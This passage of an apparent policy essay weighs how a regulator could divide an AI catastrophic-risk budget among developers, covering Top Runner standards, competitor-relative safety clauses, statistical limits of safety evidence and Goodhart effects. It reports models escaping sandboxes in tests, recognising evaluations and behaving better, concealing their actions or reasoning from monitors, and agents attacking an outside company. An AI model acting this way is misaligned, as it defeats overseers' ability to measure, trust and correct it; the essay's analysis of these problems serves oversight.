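If the old rate of 0.9 per cent had continued, about a quarter of the gain in the first phase would have come anyway. The study has no comparison group, but any other cause would have had to start and stop on the same dates as the standards. Companies did little once they had met a target. The gains also became more expensive. Arakawa and Akimoto found that the first standard had no significant effect on prices, but that the second raised the price of an air conditioner by 19 per cent.

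It is less clear that copying the best product works better than an ordinary minimum standard. Siderius and Nakagami (2013), in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, compared the Japanese programme with the EU's Ecodesign rules, which set a minimum that every product must meet. They considered the savings roughly similar, at 11 per cent of household electricity in Japan and 16 per cent in the EU. They recommend that Japan replace its sales-weighted average with a true minimum, because a minimum is easier to enforce. The average may already have worked as a minimum in practice, since Nordqvist found that manufacturers had withdrawn all their substandard models by the target years.

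Japanese households nevertheless used more electricity after the programme began. Inoue and Matsumoto (2019), in *An examination of losses in energy savings after the Japanese Top Runner*, used a national household survey to find out why. Each air conditioner used less electricity, but households owned more of them. Refrigerators used more electricity each because people bought bigger ones. Like other limits on intensity, the standard did not limit total electricity use.

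### Comparing six developers

Suppose six companies build the most capable AI models. An EU-style benchmark, based on the best 10 per cent, would be a single company's result, because 10 per cent of six is less than one. A mistake in measuring that company would change the standard for all the others. Yardstick competition would compare each company with the average of the other five, so a single mistake would matter less, but each company's result would still make up a fifth of every rival's standard.

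It would also be hard to adjust for differences between the six. Their models vary in how capable they are, how many people use them, whether anyone can download them, and how much of the developer's own research they carry out. A regulator predicting one developer's risk from those four characteristics would have only the other five developers to learn from. A simple statistical model with four characteristics and a constant can fit any five results exactly, so the fit would not show whether the adjustment was right.

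Yardstick competition also penalises developers for helping each other. In the three-company example, if A gives C a safety method that lowers C's intensity from 1.0 to 0.8, the yardsticks for both A and B fall. After scaling to the budget, A's allowance drops from 56.3 to 55.6 and B's from 29.6 to 28.6, while C's rises from 14.1 to 15.9. A's loss is small, but it gives A a reason to keep the safety method secret that it would not have without the scheme.

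A developer loses far more by disclosing a danger. If A discovers that its intensity is really 0.6, it needs more allowances for each unit of output, and its rivals' yardsticks rise. A's allowance falls to 52.6 and its permitted output from 141 to 88, while B and C receive more. The cut is appropriate if the danger is real. But A could have avoided the cut by not looking for the danger or not reporting it, and B and C would then have faced stricter yardsticks than they should have.

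A Top Runner standard would reduce the influence of poor performers, since only the best result matters, but it assumes that the best result can be repeated, which may not be true for AI. A manufacturer that builds an efficient refrigerator this year can build it again next year. The safest AI developer, however, may have low risk because its models are weaker, and it may be unable to keep its risk as low once they become more capable. A working group that added expected progress to today's best result could then set a target that no developer could meet. The long lead times are also a problem, because even the shortest Japanese target period, three years, is long in an industry that replaces its leading models within months.

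Japan deals with a similar problem in televisions by letting the target rise with screen size. Otherwise, the standard for a 21-inch set might be based on a 15-inch one, and manufacturers would have to stop making the larger size. An AI regulator could likewise accept more risk from more capable models. That would make the comparison fairer but remove the pressure to hold back capability, and developers might build more capable models, much as Japanese households bought bigger refrigerators.

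The best available practice may also be inadequate. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the strongest commitment any of the 12 developers had made on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent but still far below the researchers' standard. For analysing and evaluating risk, it would score only 39 per cent. The calculation resembles a Top Runner standard for safety policies. Every company could reach this score by copying existing commitments, which is a good argument for requiring at least that much, but there is no assurance that the result would be safe.

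### A relative rule under an absolute limit

Supporters of comparison can reply that comparisons need not determine how much risk is acceptable. The regulator can fix the budget separately and use comparisons only to divide it. The regulator can also set a maximum intensity above which a developer gets no allowance and may not proceed, even if it is the best in the industry.

The need for such a limit is clearest when something affects every developer at once. Suppose a new way of bypassing safeguards doubles all three intensities. The yardsticks also double, so before scaling, the developers could keep the same output while creating twice the risk. In ordinary price regulation, this adjustment is an advantage because a rise in the cost of electricity is no firm's fault. With catastrophic risk, the regulator needs developers to cut back regardless of who is at fault. A fixed budget of 100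 units would force them to halve their output.

A drawback of this reply is that a regulator must measure risk in absolute terms to enforce an absolute limit. Comparison is appealing largely because it seems to avoid this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, while meaningful comparisons can be possible even when the probabilities are uncertain. A regulator that knew only that developer A was twice as safe as developer B could divide a risk budget between them, but it could not tell whether they were staying within it.

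Other industries partly avoid the difficulty because their existing systems are tolerably safe. European transport regulators use a French principle called GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is a demanding requirement for a railway with a long record, but it would be reassuring for AI only if current systems were acceptably safe, which nobody has shown.

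### Policies that follow the least careful competitor

When one developer becomes reckless, the standard for the others depends heavily on the choice of comparator. Suppose six developers each create 1 unit of risk per unit of output, and one of them then rises to 10. For the other five, a standard based on the best developer or on the median of their rivals stays at 1. The yardstick formula uses the mean of their rivals, which rises to 2.8. A standard that lets each developer match the worst one rises to 10.

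Some AI companies' policies contain versions of that last rule. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version went much further, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would then urge the US government to regulate.

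OpenAI added a similar clause with more conditions in April 2025. The company must rigorously confirm the competitor's position, conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy lets it reduce security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

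At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the comparison affects whether a model counts as dangerous in the first place. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond what public research and existing tools offer. Meta's threshold is the hardest to meet, since a model is critical only if the catastrophe in question "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical. GovAI could not tell how Meta applies the definition.

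One reasonable argument for taking competitors into account is that if terrorists can already download a model that helps them make a weapon, strict safeguards on an equally capable model may be burdensome without preventing much harm. Williams and colleagues accept this argument but doubt that companies can establish the facts it depends on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors may keep their safeguards confidential.

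The strength of the companies' argument also depends on the type of risk. For misuse, it relies on the assumptions that attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining it with another. GovAI considers the last assumption unlikely. For accidents such as harmful medical advice, total harm grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because two models that each carry a 1 per cent chance of it create roughly twice the risk of one.

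OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its competitor would not by itself stop standards from falling. In the example with one reckless developer at 10 units, the other five could all rise from 1 to 9 and each still claim to be safer than the reckless one. If each developer produces one unit of output and the risks add up, total risk would rise from 15 to 55 units. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. GovAI also warns of a slower decline through changes that each seem negligible.

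Courts may not accept the excuse either. The brief compares the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some legal systems would hold all the owners liable. An AI company that had identified a danger, introduced safeguards and then weakened them would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

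### Anthropic's 2026 policy change

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The earlier clause applied when a competitor was both dangerous and careless. Under the new policy, a competitor's safeguards matter less than its position in the race. A company in second place would not have to pause, even if every rival were more careful. If all developers adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one could have a significant lead. None would have to pause when the leaders were close together, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

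The change is easier to defend for a single company. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes over its customers and researchers, total risk may rise, just as it can when strict rules in one country push production to another. That reason would not apply to a rule that covered all developers at once. A risk budget would have to limit every developer, regardless of rank.

### Public safety rankings

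Regulators comparing developers today would have to start with rankings by non-profit organisations. In SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues grouped weighted criteria under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons, so outsiders can check their judgement. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent.

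The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a broader range of company conduct than Stelling and colleagues' assessment. They count 33 indicators in it, about half as many as in their own. The index's top grade in July 2026 was a C+, which went to Anthropic.

The two organisations rank the same developer first but disagree about what to measure. The institute's wider scope can cover what companies do as well as what they promise, but it requires judgements about practices that outsiders may not be able to see. The scales also give different impressions, since a C+ sounds like a modest pass while 34 per cent is well short of SaferAI's standard.

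Neither result could be used as a risk intensity. A regulator that allocated allowances in proportion to SaferAI's scores would give Anthropic more than four times as much per unit of output as Cohere, but the scores do not show that Anthropic's models are four times safer. A developer with a worse policy can still create less risk if its models are too weak to do as much damage.

The weights affect the ranking too. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 75 per cent for governance but 39 per cent for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries but may have to wait for better methods of analysing AI risk. Companies also differ widely on governance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero. Giving governance more weight would therefore favour companies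 with familiar corporate structures, even if they understood the dangers of their models no better than their competitors did.

Publishing a ranking can still put pressure on companies. Stelling and colleagues argue that a ranking shows which commitments are feasible, since a company can't easily call a measure impractical once a rival has adopted it. But a company can keep its rank while standards fall. Anthropic received the institute's best grade five months after dropping its pledge to pause.

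## How much safety a developer can demonstrate

To calculate a risk intensity, a regulator needs evidence about how often things go wrong, but catastrophes are expected to be rare. A developer with a 1-in-100 chance of causing one this year will almost certainly end the year with a clean record, as will a developer with a 1-in-10,000 chance, so a clean year does little to show which of them is safer.

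### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. This bound is close to 3/*n*, so a developer whose system completes 100 trials without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

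To show with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure. One failure would raise this to about 47,000. If the regulator accepted 50 per cent confidence, the developer would still need about 7,000 system-years without a failure.

In the three-developer example, the scaled uniform benchmark rule gives A, B and C yearly risk allowances of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 per cent. To prove compliance from its record alone, A would need 6,000 years without a catastrophe, B would need 10,000 and C would need 15,000. Each calendar year adds only one year to a developer's record, because the allowance covers the risk that its whole operation causes a catastrophe. Five years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of 45 per cent.

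Running many copies of a model provides only limited evidence that it is safe. If a flaw appears only when the model gets access to a new tool, running a million copies without that tool will not reveal it.

Even heavy use can demonstrate only a limited degree of safety. Suppose a company handles 2.5 billion prompts in a day, the figure *AI Cap-and-Trade* uses for OpenAI, and none of them leads to a serious failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1.2 per billion prompts, but at that rate the same traffic would produce about three failures the next day. A clean record is weak evidence about any period much longer or busier than the one it covers. If a developer doubles its output because of a good record, that record therefore becomes less informative about what happens next.

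Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours of testing without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. Testers would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to establish an even chance that it will run for another billion.

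An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, for instance because the design is simple. In one version of the formula, someone who expects a median of *b* hours before the first failure should expect *b* + *t*₀ after *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure. If a regulator requires a median of a million hours and the developer can test for only 1,000, the regulator must already expect a median of 999,000 before the test, because the test adds only 1,000.

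Even aviation has not solved this problem. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excluded software faults. According to the industry's guidance for software, no method could estimate the probability of such faults with enough confidence, so the guidance set out good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms.

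Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is correct. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that it set one numerical limit for all software. What a developer can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, and they want every claim to come with a stated level of confidence.

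Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose putting any probabilities on design faults, because the numbers tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a dispute over which safety practices work best is already a dispute over how often accidents will happen. A risk budget works only if they are right, because a regulator can't divide up a total risk without numbers.

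### Why a new model weakens an old record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, because testing finds the most frequent faults first.

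A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it may be. Engineers can be confident in the repaired program only after running it for a long time again. They partly avoid this by making small changes and leaving each version in service long enough to build its own record.

AI developers replace their models too quickly to build a long safety record for any one of them. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release when the new model did worse in internal tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. The tests caught the problem before release, but a regulator that had relied on the older model's record to judge its successor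 would have been wrong.

A regulator might instead trust the developer's methods, if these have produced safe models before. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that released a safe model every month for five years would have 60 successes, which leaves a 1.6 per cent chance that the next model is unsafe. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,998 safe models. These estimates assume that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers try to make each one more capable.

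### Evidence that a model lacks a capability

Capability tests avoid much of the difficulty, because a model with the dangerous ability would succeed often. Suppose a model able to carry out some step in making a weapon would succeed in at least one attempt in ten. Thirty failed attempts in a row would then rule out the ability with 95 per cent confidence, provided the testers gave the model good tools and it performed as well as it could. The result is strongest when the model fails at easy steps even with expert help.

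This kind of evidence becomes unavailable as models improve. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, as Bengio and colleagues report. OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", its highest category of danger, for cyberattacks. In September 2026, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe because it is incapable of such attacks.

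Developers also lack a common scale for capability. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time, before a model passes a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures to help create a shared measure, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from internal code.

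### Evidence that safeguards hold

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Weak safeguards are easy to identify. An attacker who gets ten attempts at prompt injection still succeeds about half the time, so each attempt has roughly a 7 per cent chance of working. An attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

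Strong safeguards are harder to prove. A developer could automate 30,000 attacks and, if all of them failed, calculate an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the attack success rate. But the formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, and attackers look for whatever the tests left out. One crowdsourced study that Bengio and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Single-prompt tests and refusal rates may also fail to reveal how a model behaves in practice, according to an Anthropic paper from November 2026 reported in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user has rephrased it several times.

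If anyone can download a model, the developer's own tests have even less value. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed the unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 1 per cent of attacks. If their failures were independent, both would miss only 1 attack in 10,000. But suppose 2 per cent of attacks are unusually hard, and each filter independently misses half of those and catches everything else. Each filter still misses 1 per cent, but together they miss 50 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs were difficult for all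 of them.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also cause harm when nobody asks it to, so behavioural tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it lies or tries to leave its *sandbox*, a sealed environment for running software. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A rate that high is easy to measure, but estimating the risk from it is much harder, because the regulator would also need to know how often ordinary use resembles the test, how often an attempt would succeed, and what the model would do next.

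The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Suppose it recognises a fraction *w* of the tests and always behaves well in those. The misbehaviour rate that testers observe is then (1 − *w*) times the rate when the model thinks the situation is real. If *w* is 90 per cent, the true rate is ten times the measured one. In that case, 30,000 clean trials count as only 3,000, and the upper bound on the true rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, testers learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

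OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the true rate of misbehaviour would be at most 1.25 times the measured rate, if the developer could detect every case of recognition. The developer might find some cases in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. A factor of 1.25 would also be too small if models recognised the most serious tests most often. That seems plausible, since a scenario in which a model could seize control of a data centre is hard to make realistic.

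Actual use has already revealed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. In response, OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned, argues that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment.

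### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

Developers can look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning instead of waiting for bad behaviour. A model that writes "I will cheat on this task" is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see this reasoning during training, because a model penalised for suspicious thoughts might learn to hide them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this evidence may be weaker for more capable models, where a regulator needs it most.

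Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model. In principle, it could reveal that a model is being deceptive or recognizes a test, even if the model never says so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, describes a more modest plan at OpenAI, where researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly monitor and debug training runs.

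Finding hidden deception would be strong evidence of danger, but finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the method would have detected it. If a method detects a fraction *d* of cases, *n* clean inspections provide only as much evidence as *dn* clean inspections with a perfect method. Researchers could estimate *d* by planting faults in a model and counting how many the method finds, but faults that arise on their own may look different from planted ones.

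### What a safety case adds

A safety case combines such evidence, but it applies only to "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A case for a chatbot therefore does not cover the same model once it can run code. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases and wrote that a full one should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is the figure a risk budget needs. It also thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible.

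A safety case can split an untestable claim into parts that are easier to test. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt sabotage and its containment to fail. Showing directly that both happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 clean trials. Showing that each happens in fewer than 1 in 100 takes only 300 clean trials each, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent, and a capable model might wait to attempt sabotage until its containment was weak.

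In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

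The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents, but not deployment. Under them, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. During training, the company therefore depends heavily on containment and monitoring and keeps frontier models off the live internet.

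These are sensible precautions, but they don't yield a risk intensity. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in older industries, where standards recommend stricter practices for more critical software. Even engineers who used one of the main standards could not agree on what failure rate to expect from following it, and few people had collected evidence on how well the practices worked.

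The chance that a safety case is wrong can add more risk than the safety case estimates. Suppose a safety case estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, the regulator is 95 per cent confident in the reasoning, and the risk is 1 in 100 if the reasoning is wrong. The average risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. About five-sixths of that comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Further testing that reduced the estimated risk to zero would therefore cut the total by only about a sixth, whereas raising confidence in the reasoning to 99 per cent would cut it by about two-thirds.

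### What outside auditors can establish

Independent auditors can increase that confidence. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models working against their creators:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it in internal use.
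- Monitors would have detected the reasoning behind any attempt.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If the monitors missed most attempts, an auditor who found none in a million runs would learn little.

Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deception, is checking these claims at OpenAI. Under agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026, a team of six from Apollo is working inside the company for four months. The team has access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something,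 Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

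An audit can show that a developer ran the tests it claims, and it can uncover evidence the developer overlooked. But it cannot supply the thousands of years of experience needed to confirm a very low failure rate, so a regulator would still have to allocate allowances using estimates that could be wrong by a large factor.

### When one estimate is wrong

Suppose developer A's intensity is measured at 0.4 but is really 1.2, while B and C are correctly measured at 0.6 and 1.0. Before the scheme starts, A, B and C produce 100, 60 and 40 units of output. The budget is 100 units of risk.

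| Rule | A's permitted output | A's true risk | True total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 120 | 196 |
| Uniform benchmark of 0.4, not scaled up | 100 | 120 | 160 |
| Grandfathering | 86 | 103 | 169 |
| Uniform benchmark, scaled to the budget | 125 | 150 | 200 |
| Yardstick competition | 141 | 169 | 213 |
| Merit share | 160 | 192 | 228 |

Every rule appears to meet the budget, but the last three leave society with more risk than no scheme would. They move activity from B and C to A, which is actually the most dangerous of the three. The merit share does the most harm because it responds most strongly to measured safety, which is also why it produced the highest output when the measurements were right.

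Errors in the other direction don't fully offset this. If A's true intensity were a third of the measured figure instead of three times as high, total risk under the scaled uniform rule would be 67. Overestimating intensity by a factor of three therefore removes only 33 units of risk, while underestimating it by the same factor adds 100.

The problem gets worse because the rules permit more output from developers whose intensity is underestimated. For example, suppose two developers each have a true intensity of 0.6 and the same current output. By chance, the regulator measures one at half its true intensity and the other at double. Under the uniform rule, each gets an allowance of 50, which permits outputs of about 167 and 42, and their true total risk is 125. Under the merit share, they get allowances of 80 and 20, which permit outputs of about 267 and 17, and their true total risk is 170.

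In this example, most of the output comes from the developer whose risk the regulator happened to underestimate, even though nobody cheated and the measurement method is unbiased. The effect grows stronger the more the rule rewards a low estimate, and deliberate gaming would add to it.

### Allowing for the error

A regulator could base decisions on the upper end of each estimate. Suppose the upper bounds are 1.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.5 for C. Under the scaled uniform rule, the developers keep their allowances of 50, 30 and 20, but dividing them by these higher intensities lowers their outputs to about 42, 33 and 13. If A's intensity really is 1.2, the true total is 83, which is within the budget.

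Using the upper bound cuts output by more than half, even when the original estimates were right. Developers would have good reason to collect more evidence, since a narrower range would let them do more. But for rare catastrophes, the bound may depend mostly on how long a developer has been testing. Two developers with 1,000 clean trials each have the same upper bound of 3 in 1,000, even if one is a hundred times safer than the other. The regulator would then reward the amount of testing, which favours older and larger companies. A statistical bound also doesn't account for the possibility that the developer ran the wrong tests.

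Alternatively, the regulator could reward verifiable safeguards and ignore estimates of risk. A developer might receive half its allowance automatically and the rest once an auditor confirmed, for instance, that its training computers had no internet connection and that monitors could stop a run. These checks resemble the key control indicators that Campos and colleagues pair with levels of capability. A would no longer receive a larger allowance because of its mistaken intensity.

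Such a rule would lose the direct link to a risk budget, because nobody knows how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Developers would also get no credit for improvements that weren't on the list, such as building a less capable model. And the list would need frequent revision. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, and OpenAI then concluded that sandboxes alone were not enough.

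The third option is to sort developers into a few broad tiers. Suppose the regulator assigns an intensity of 0.75 to every developer with an estimate up to 0.75, and 1.5 to every developer with an estimate between 0.75 and 1.5. A and B fall into the safer tier and C into the other. The table compares tiers with the two kinds of estimate, using the scaled uniform rule throughout.

| Intensity used | Permitted output | Total risk if the estimates are right | Total risk if A is really 1.2 |
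|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 195 | 100 | 200 |
| Upper bound | 88 | 50 | 83 |
| Two tiers | 120 | 64 | 117 |

The tiers limit the damage because no developer can claim an intensity below 0.75, much as British nuclear guidelines limited the reliability anyone could claim for software. But A is still in the wrong tier. A small error near a boundary also has a large effect, since a measurement of 0.76 instead of 0.74 halves the amount a developer is allowed to produce.

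AI companies already use broad categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards at two thresholds, High and Critical. These thresholds are based on how dangerous a model's abilities are rather than how safely the company handles them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

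Broad tiers weaken the incentive that justified the scheme. Developer A could cut its intensity from 0.7 to 0.4, stay in the same tier and gain nothing. Narrower tiers would reward that improvement, but only if the regulator could detect it. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, tiers much narrower than that will sort developers partly by luck.

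## What happens to safety measures once allowances depend on them

The measurement errors in the previous section were accidental. A developer whose allowance depends on a safety score also has a reason to raise that score, and some ways of raising it leave the risk unchanged.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). In its general form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards depend on it.

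### Four ways a safety score can fail

*Selecting on noise* needs no bad intentions. Suppose true safety averages 60 points, and the test's random error varies as much as true safety does. If both follow a bell curve, a developer's expected safety is

average + (score − average) × *V*ₛ / (*V*ₛ + *V*ₑ)

where *V*ₛ is the variance of true safety and *V*ₑ the variance of the error. A developer that scores 90 should expect a true value of 75, because half of its lead is probably luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. A regulator that knew both variances could still discount every score accordingly, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest failure to correct. With only six developers, though, a regulator would struggle to estimate the variances.

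El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that optimizing a measure too hard can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. For AI, the case to worry about is a model that has an excellent score but could cause a catastrophe.

A developer can also push a score *beyond the range where it tracked safety*. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Among models that refuse between 60 and 90 per cent of dangerous requests, the ones that refuse more may be safer. But a developer that trains its model to refuse 99.9 per cent may have taught it to reject anything worded like a test question, which does little against an attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking steps.

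*Neglect of what is unmeasured* is an idea from economics, not one of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for one task draws effort away from others. If the safety score covers biological and cyber misuse but not theft of the model, a developer might move its security engineers to the misuse tests, which would raise its score but make the model easier to steal.

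The last failure is *manipulation*. A developer could train on the test questions, submit an unusually cautious version of its model, or record a serious incident as a minor one.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence of what firms do in this position, because regulators have let large banks estimate their own risk for almost two decades and can compare those estimates with what happened later.

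A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The capital required for a loan is typically 8 per cent of its value multiplied by a *risk weight*. Under the standard approach, an unsecured €100 loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 per cent, so it needs €8 of capital. Since 2007, under an agreement called Basel II, approved banks have been able to use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this into a risk weight. If the estimate is 0.38 per cent, the same loan needs €5.19 of capital. A given reduction in the estimate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low.

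*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how this worked in Germany, using central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, which took up to five years. During that period, a bank estimated default risks for all of its portfolios, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected how much capital it had to hold.

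Some companies had loans from two banks, one in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default, so their figures should have been similar. But for the same company in the same year, the estimates in approved portfolios, which affected capital, were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

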